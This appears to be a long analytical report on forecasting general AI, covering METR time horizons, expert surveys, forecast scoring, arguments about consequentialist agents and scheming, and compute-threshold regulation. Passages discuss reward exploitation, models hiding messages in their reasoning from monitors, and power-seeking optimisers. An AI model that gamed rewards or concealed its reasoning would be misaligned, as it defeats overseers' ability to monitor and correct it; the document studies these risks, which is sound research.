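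Even shorter tasks are scarce. In March 2026, the suite had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone could shift a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (release notes, 2026), because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. November's harder tasks raise the same problem, so the increase from one hour to 27 isn't a clean measurement of growth.

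Equal multiples of task length must also be about equally hard. Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the earlier growth looks more impressive than it was. The best models had already passed that range by March 2025, so it doesn't explain the growth since then, but nobody knows whether difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly over some range beyond 30 hours.

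The largest doubt concerns work that a program can't check, some of which METR included in its November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 2,000-hour horizon in software could therefore exist alongside a much shorter one in management, and wouldn't amount to general AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share the chart often take it as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

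#### Horizons inside the companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's reports about their internal work. At 80% reliability, METR-style estimates for similar models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

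The OpenAI success rates in the previous section allow a rough check. If METR's curve fits them, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on two figures, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved. But they suggest how Naam and METR could both be right, since agents were quickly becoming able to do longer tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

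Some of the difference in level arises because METR times people who are new to a task. An employee who knows the code could do the same work much faster. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take the employee five. This helps explain Naam's first finding but not the slow growth, which is a bigger problem for a forecast. Going from a horizon of 2.2 hours to one of 2,000 hours takes almost ten doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take until late 2030.

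#### Why the trend can outlast a method

METR's series starts with models from 2019, which developers trained only to predict text. It continued as developers added training on human preferences and then on reasoning. A trend in computation would have needed adjusting at each step, because the same number of operations now produced more ability. METR's series needs no such adjustment because it measures whether agents finish tasks. Extrapolating it assumes that developers will keep finding improvements at a similar rate, by whatever method, which can hold even if nobody can predict the next improvement.

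However, the trend did speed up when the training method changed. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It attributes the change to developers starting to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was a small part of total computation at first, so developers could expand it much faster than the total. Once it makes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total, so the analysis predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's November estimate, so there is no sign of the slowdown yet. The argument is still a good reason for caution because it draws on knowledge of how developers train models, which the trend line leaves out.

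A replacement for LLMs could also go years without appearing on the chart. RoboJEPA can't write software, so it has no time horizon on METR's tasks. If a system of that type were the route to general AI, the chart would show progress in LLMs instead until that system overtook them on METR's tasks.

Over short periods, extrapolating trends in ability has worked well. In January 2026, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. In March, a new model measured about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. But METR used harder tasks for that measurement, and the figure on the old tasks might have been higher, so she may have been right that her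 forecast was too conservative.

### Surveys of experts

Forecasters can use surveys to ask about method directly. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published answers from 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Most respondents (76%) thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

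This result doesn't show that three-quarters of experts expect a new paradigm, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. The question doesn't specify which approaches count as current or how much developers may add to them. A respondent who thought in early 2025 that LLMs would need much more reinforcement learning and some form of lasting memory could have answered "unlikely" and still expected an LLM to become general AI. Another could have given the same answer because they expected developers to abandon neural networks. The respondents also chose to take part, and few of them worked on the largest models.

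Experts did badly on a question with a clear outcome. In December 2024, another survey asked over 1,000 researchers, all of whom had published at leading conferences, when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so this doesn't refute the AAAI respondents. But it shows that expertise in machine learning does little to prevent mistakes about what existing methods can do.

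Demis Hassabis's roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing are more optimistic than the AAAI result and easier to use in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if current methods are enough, and a 40% chance if they aren't. With Hassabis's odds, the overall chance is 60%. Someone who gives current methods only a one-in-four chance of being enough gets 50%, so the disagreement about methods changes the forecast by only ten points. If the 40% were 5% instead, the same disagreement would change the forecast by 19 points, from about 43% to 24%.

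Much therefore depends on how quickly a replacement would arrive if developers needed one, which the AAAI survey didn't cover. Answering that requires a conditional forecast, a prediction of one event given another. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because, if LLMs do become general AI, nobody will learn how long the alternative would have taken.

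### Scenarios and Todd's scoring

Scenario writers combine trends with judgement to work out events month by month, so they have to say how one development leads to another. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed scenario. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores it alongside 18 months of forecasts by experts, the public, company leaders, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and Todd himself.

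| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
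| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

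Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When a test is hard, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so forecasters who add two points a year will predict scores that are far too low.

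The misses aren't independent. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised scores in both mathematics and coding, so someone who underestimated it would have got several forecasts wrong for the same reason. Todd also scores his own forecasts, though he includes some embarrassing ones, such as the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

Nearly all of this evidence tests predictions about the speed of progress. A forecaster could have predicted $100 billion of revenue without any view on how developers would train the models. Only Todd's central claim from March 2025 is about methods. Todd predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and better programs around the agents would all keep bringing gains until 2028. They have so far, but 18 months is a short test. Lindy's law, which uses only the age of the transformer,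 would have given the transformer about an 84% chance of lasting that long.

Cotra and Todd both assumed that training would stay the same, and both expected progress to be slower than it was. Their record undermines the view, often held by people who doubt current methods, that forecasts with this assumption are the optimistic extreme. It doesn't prove that current methods will reach general AI, but it removes a reason for adding years to such a forecast as a precaution.

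*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Todd cites an estimate by the scenario's own writers that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But Naam finds that its figures for task length are over 100 times what OpenAI and Google measure on their own work at 80% reliability. Evidently, revenue and benchmark scores can keep up with a scenario even when AI's ability to help reliably with research falls far behind it.

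Unlike most trend lines, the scenario also predicts specific changes in method. In early 2027, its leading company has its models think in internal vectors, which carry much more information than text, and gives them a long-term memory that also uses vectors. Published models still reason mainly in words. If developers make that change on schedule, the scenario will have predicted both a departure from today's methods and the pace of progress. None of the forecasts in Todd's table attempted to predict both.

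## What can be predicted without knowing the training method?

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive don't establish what it will be like. Someone who doesn't know how developers will train it can still try to infer some of its properties from existing AI systems, from people, or from the work it would have to do.

### Steinhardt's three anchors

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used the word "anchors" for starting points for predicting future AI. Most of his colleagues started from current systems and extended the trends. Another approach is to list what people do well and current systems do badly, and expect future systems to catch up. Steinhardt's third anchor was an ideal optimiser, an imaginary system that always finds the best way to achieve its objective.

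| Anchor | Good for predicting | Bad for predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems | The next models, and how networks learn in practice | Abilities that no system has yet |
| Humans | Which abilities will eventually appear | When they will appear, and where networks differ from people |
| An ideal optimiser | Failures that appear only in very capable systems | How real networks generalise |

Steinhardt's list of human strengths included using tools such as search engines, planning over months, and learning a subject by reading a textbook once. Agents now use tools routinely, and in software and mathematics they do work that lasts for days. They still learn far less efficiently than people. The list was a good guide to what would improve, but Steinhardt noted that it didn't show how quickly. It also didn't show in what order, and few people would have guessed that AI would help to prove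 the Riemann hypothesis before it could learn a new subject from one book.

Reasoning about an ideal optimiser is useful because it doesn't depend on what current systems can do. A system that is good at producing probable text should repeat common falsehoods, because probable text isn't always true. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a strong optimiser should tend to seek them. But people who reason this way can overlook how AI is built. Early thought experiments imagined one AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas Steinhardt expected many systems with a range of abilities, which is what exists in 2026.

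In a thought experiment, Steinhardt asked what would happen if agents learned mostly from their context while in use. Their behaviour might then depend less on what training had rewarded and more on whatever drives they happened to have. The change could also be sudden, because learning from context is fast. Agents now learn during long jobs while their parameters stay frozen. But in Asawa and colleagues' test, memory of earlier tasks closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so most of what agents can do still comes from training.

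#### Changes of kind from scale alone

Steinhardt wanted several anchors because he expected trends to break. He had already complained, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), that other researchers recognised emergence without following it to its conclusions. Emergence means that more of the same thing behaves in a new way. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed closely, starts a nuclear reaction. Similarly, GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples in its prompt, which smaller models did badly. Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

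Longer training can have the same effect. In a 2021 experiment with small logic and arithmetic problems, networks fitted their training data perfectly after 1,000 steps but failed on nearly all new examples. After about 100,000 steps, their scores on new examples rose suddenly, and by a million steps they were almost perfect.

Steinhardt dated four large shifts in machine learning to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends would break more and more often. He acknowledged that his list probably favoured recent events, as Scott Alexander's list of landmarks does.

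Later events only partly support him. The sudden improvement on planning problems with disguised names, for example, came from a new training stage, not from scale. A score can also rise suddenly when the underlying skill improves smoothly, because small gains in reliability on each decision compound over a long task. In that case, someone who measured single decisions could have predicted the jump.

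Steinhardt later gave the anchors rough weights: 4 for current systems, 3 for complex systems such as economies and ecosystems, 2 for thought experiments, and only 0.3 for humans, who are a single example. Many people who expect a new paradigm rely far more on the human example, as Steven Byrnes does when he argues from the cortex.

### Gillen and Barnett's argument from the task

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) start by asking what an AI would have to be like to carry out research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer.

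Nobody can write out the steps of such a project in advance. Whoever assigns it can only describe the outcome, such as a treatment that removes all of a patient's cancer cells and leaves the rest intact. The AI will meet many kinds of obstacle that nobody foresaw. It can't have memorised a response to each one, so it must work out new strategies, and it needs a way to recognise which of them lead to the outcome. Gillen and Barnett conclude that its behaviour will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their results.

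They define a consequentialist goal by what success depends on. If *A* stands for the system's early actions, *S* for the later state of the world and *G* for success, then

*P*(*G* | *S*, *A*) = *P*(*G* | *S*).

We can judge whether a system achieved its goal from the outcome alone, but to judge whether it obeyed a constraint such as "always act kindly", we have to look at its actions instead. Many tasks combine a goal with constraints. In chess, for example, the goal is checkmate and the rules limit the moves.

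Barnett and Gillen also argue that a system needs far less computation if it solves problems as it meets them than if it prepares for every possible one. Suppose a field has a million possible obstacles, each taking the same effort to solve, and a project runs into 100 of them. Preparing for all of them would take 10,000 times as much computation as solving the 100 when they come up. A system that solves problems as it meets them can also deal with obstacles that nobody anticipated.

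This part of the argument doesn't mention transformers, text or rewards, so it should apply equally to the systems that LeCun, Silver and Byrnes have in mind. The argument's next claim, that the AI will pursue goals its developers didn't intend, does depend on the training method, because it assumes that developers give feedback on a model's outputs and update the model accordingly. Next-token prediction and MuZero's training both fit this description. Many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training, so the feedback can't single out the intended one. A system that received its goal separately might avoid this problem. For example, a person can give the planner for V-JEPA 2 a photograph of the desired result.

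#### The step that carries the weight

The argument depends most on the claim in one of Gillen and Barnett's headings, "Robustness to diverse obstacles is driven by consequentialism". For a single project, this is nearly true by definition, because a system that reaches an outcome despite 100 unforeseen obstacles has behaved as though it were pursuing that outcome. This doesn't show that the system has a lasting goal of its own that it would pursue outside the project. It might plan towards whatever its instructions describe and then stop, or people might direct some of the work. Gillen and Barnett say that the system needn't be a perfect optimiser and may still obey constraints.

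In early 2024, Gillen and Barnett could say only that GPT-4 looked consequentialist on tasks close to its training and often failed when it met new obstacles. The agents of 2026 provide a better test. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem is comparable to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, one of Gillen and Barnett's examples of a large project. OpenAI could specify only the outcome, and its agents had to find a way to reach it and fix their mistakes over 88 hours. Weaker agents also fit the argument, since those in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' simulation planned carelessly and failed most of their tasks.

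People still do part of the planning in many cases, as Levent Alpöge did on the Riemann hypothesis. Gillen and Barnett accept that people can stay involved, but think this would keep research at roughly human speed. They use "doing" research to mean something like making it 30 times as fast, which would leave people about 3% of the work. Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold gain in productivity, well short of 30-fold, and METR's estimate of the company's actual acceleration is far lower.

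No system has reached the level the argument is about. Mathematics also presents less varied obstacles than curing cancer, which would require laboratories and patients. So far, agents that can overcome new obstacles do plan towards outcomes, as Gillen and Barnett predicted, but success at a task can't show whether an agent also has goals beyond it.

### The dispute over Ruthenis's claim

If general AI must plan towards outcomes, systems that hardly do so may be poor evidence about it. Thane Ruthenis (2023) took this idea much further in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. Optimists were citing studies of LLMs as evidence that AI would not scheme against people. Ruthenis accepted the studies but thought they were about a different kind of system that was also called "AI". The original fears about AI were based on people, who can deceive one another and fight over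 small differences in values.

On this view, if LLMs can't plot, they probably won't become general AI. The same properties make them safe and limit what they can do, so anyone who removes the limits also removes the safety. Ruthenis worried that developers would make a seemingly small change to an LLM, still think of it as an LLM, and fail to notice that the old reassurances no longer applied.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI no smarter than people could still be extremely useful if it were faster and cheaper. He also suggested that an LLM agent might be able to replace human researchers even if a single pass through its network was too weak for hidden plotting. It would then have to do all its serious planning in written words, which people could read. Ruthenis had ruled out this kind of system, but Greenblatt gave it about a 15% chance, and another commenter thought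 it much more likely. Greenblatt agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence of how more powerful systems will behave, but thought that careful experiments on current AI could provide significant data.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned how Ruthenis could be so confident about the inner workings of systems that don't exist. He argued that an analogy between humans and future AI is informative only if the same mechanism produces the behaviour in both. Someone could just as easily generalise from people's tendency to care about one another and not destroy the world. Turner still put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%, but he expected dangerous agents to come from the programs built around models rather than from secret plans inside the models.

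Ruthenis conceded that the title "might not have been the most accurate" and may have come partly from a taste for clickbait, but mostly stood by it. Ruthenis's narrower restatement was that current models may lack some of the important processes in a general AI's thinking, so it is risky to assume that general AI will share their limitations. Ruthenis agreed that current systems show how training shapes a network.

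One commenter thought the evidence from LLMs favoured the possibility of much faster science without dangerous goals by odds of between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. This is modest evidence, but far more than "nearly no data", and it would move someone who started at 50% to between 60% and 67%.

#### What has been learned since

When pressed, Ruthenis described a result that would count as significant evidence against the view. An agent writing software runs into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognises it, develops several layers of new theory, tests the theory, and produces a working program. Agents would have to do this often and in most fields, about as easily as GPT-4 could write a graduate-level essay.

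AI systems have now done the hardest part of this by solving open mathematical problems. But they have succeeded mostly in fields where a program can check the answer, so they do not yet meet the condition of succeeding in most fields.

Ruthenis's more general predictions look worse. Ruthenis wrote in the essay that LLMs and similar systems would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries", and expected in the comments that turning LLMs into general agents through written reasoning would take too much computation. Within a year, OpenAI released o1. In 2025, Ruthenis repeated in *A Bear Case* that no known line of progress would be enough for general AI, shortly before reinforcement learning brought large gains.

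However, Ruthenis said in the essay that LLMs were safe only while developers kept the 2023 training setup, which they have since changed. Reasoning models are the kind of modified LLM that Ruthenis warned about. The essay was wrong about what LLMs could do, but people who cite studies of 2023 chatbots as evidence that today's agents are safe are making the mistake described in it.

### Does safety research carry over?

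Steinhardt disagreed with people who rely on thought experiments mainly because he thought well-chosen experiments on current systems could reveal a lot about future ones. His essay on this, recorded by BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* podcast, looks for findings that still held after an emergent change. Deep learning was too young to provide many, so he also used examples from biology.

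Turner's point about shared mechanisms suggests that an individual finding should carry over to a new system if its cause is still present there.

| Finding or technique | What it depends on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems exploit flaws in their rewards | A reward that only approximates what people want | Training without such rewards |
| People can monitor a model by reading its reasoning | Reasoning in words | Reasoning in internal vectors |
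| Models absorb a rough version of human values from text | Pretraining on human writing | Learning from reward alone |
| Tests before release describe the model in use | Frozen parameters | Continual learning |

The finding in the first row has already survived a large change of method, from OpenAI's boat-racing agents to language models.

Monitoring a model's reasoning is more fragile. In the discussion of Ruthenis's essay, one participant hoped to preserve this monitoring but saw reasoning in words as a temporary stage, because they thought it unlikely to be the most efficient design. They also expected training to teach models to hide things in their reasoning. One possible check is to have a second model paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the first model's performance drops. A drop would suggest that the exact wording carried a hidden message. This check would not work on a model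 that reasons in vectors, even if it were still a transformer pretrained on text.

### Would rules based on computation catch a new method?

Governments often use the amount of training computation to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework set the threshold at 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such rules because larger training runs have produced more capable and potentially more dangerous models. It recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

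Most criticism of the thresholds has been that they will cover too many models. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, objected that a proposed American threshold could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

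In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, which raises the opposite concern, that a compute threshold could miss such a system. If the card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would take more than 3,000 years to reach the EU's threshold. To cover a year of training on one card, the threshold would have to be about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That would also cover RoboJEPA's largest run, which used about 30 times as many operations but only about a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

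Byrnes therefore thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where all the large data centres are and what they are running. Ruthenis suggested encouraging developers to scale LLMs and discouraging research on new architectures. Byrnes doubts that governments could discourage this research, because it consists of people experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He adds that campaigns against LLMs may help these researchers, who can present their work as a safer alternative.

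Even if Byrnes's guess is right, a method that worked on one card would probably work better on 10,000. The strongest systems might still come from large data centres, where governments could watch for them. This argument fails if Byrnes is also right that a small group could get from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in 30 person-years or less, because the group might finish before anyone else had scaled up the method.

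#### The problem without a new paradigm

Better versions of current training methods are already making compute thresholds less reliable. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule with that threshold would have missed them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. One such proposal would let developers publish better methods because inspectors would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest of the year's Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

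Monitoring data centres may still work after a legal threshold has stopped being useful. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, then in just under six years one gaming card running for a year could achieve what takes 10²⁶ operations today. The trend may not last that long, since some improvements help only at large scale. If it did, regulators would face the problem Byrnes raises even without his new paradigm.

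Rules can also apply to what developers do or what their systems can do. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would adjust automatically to better methods, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the computation used. But as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. An agent that learned entirely from reward, as David Silver proposes, would have no pretraining loss.
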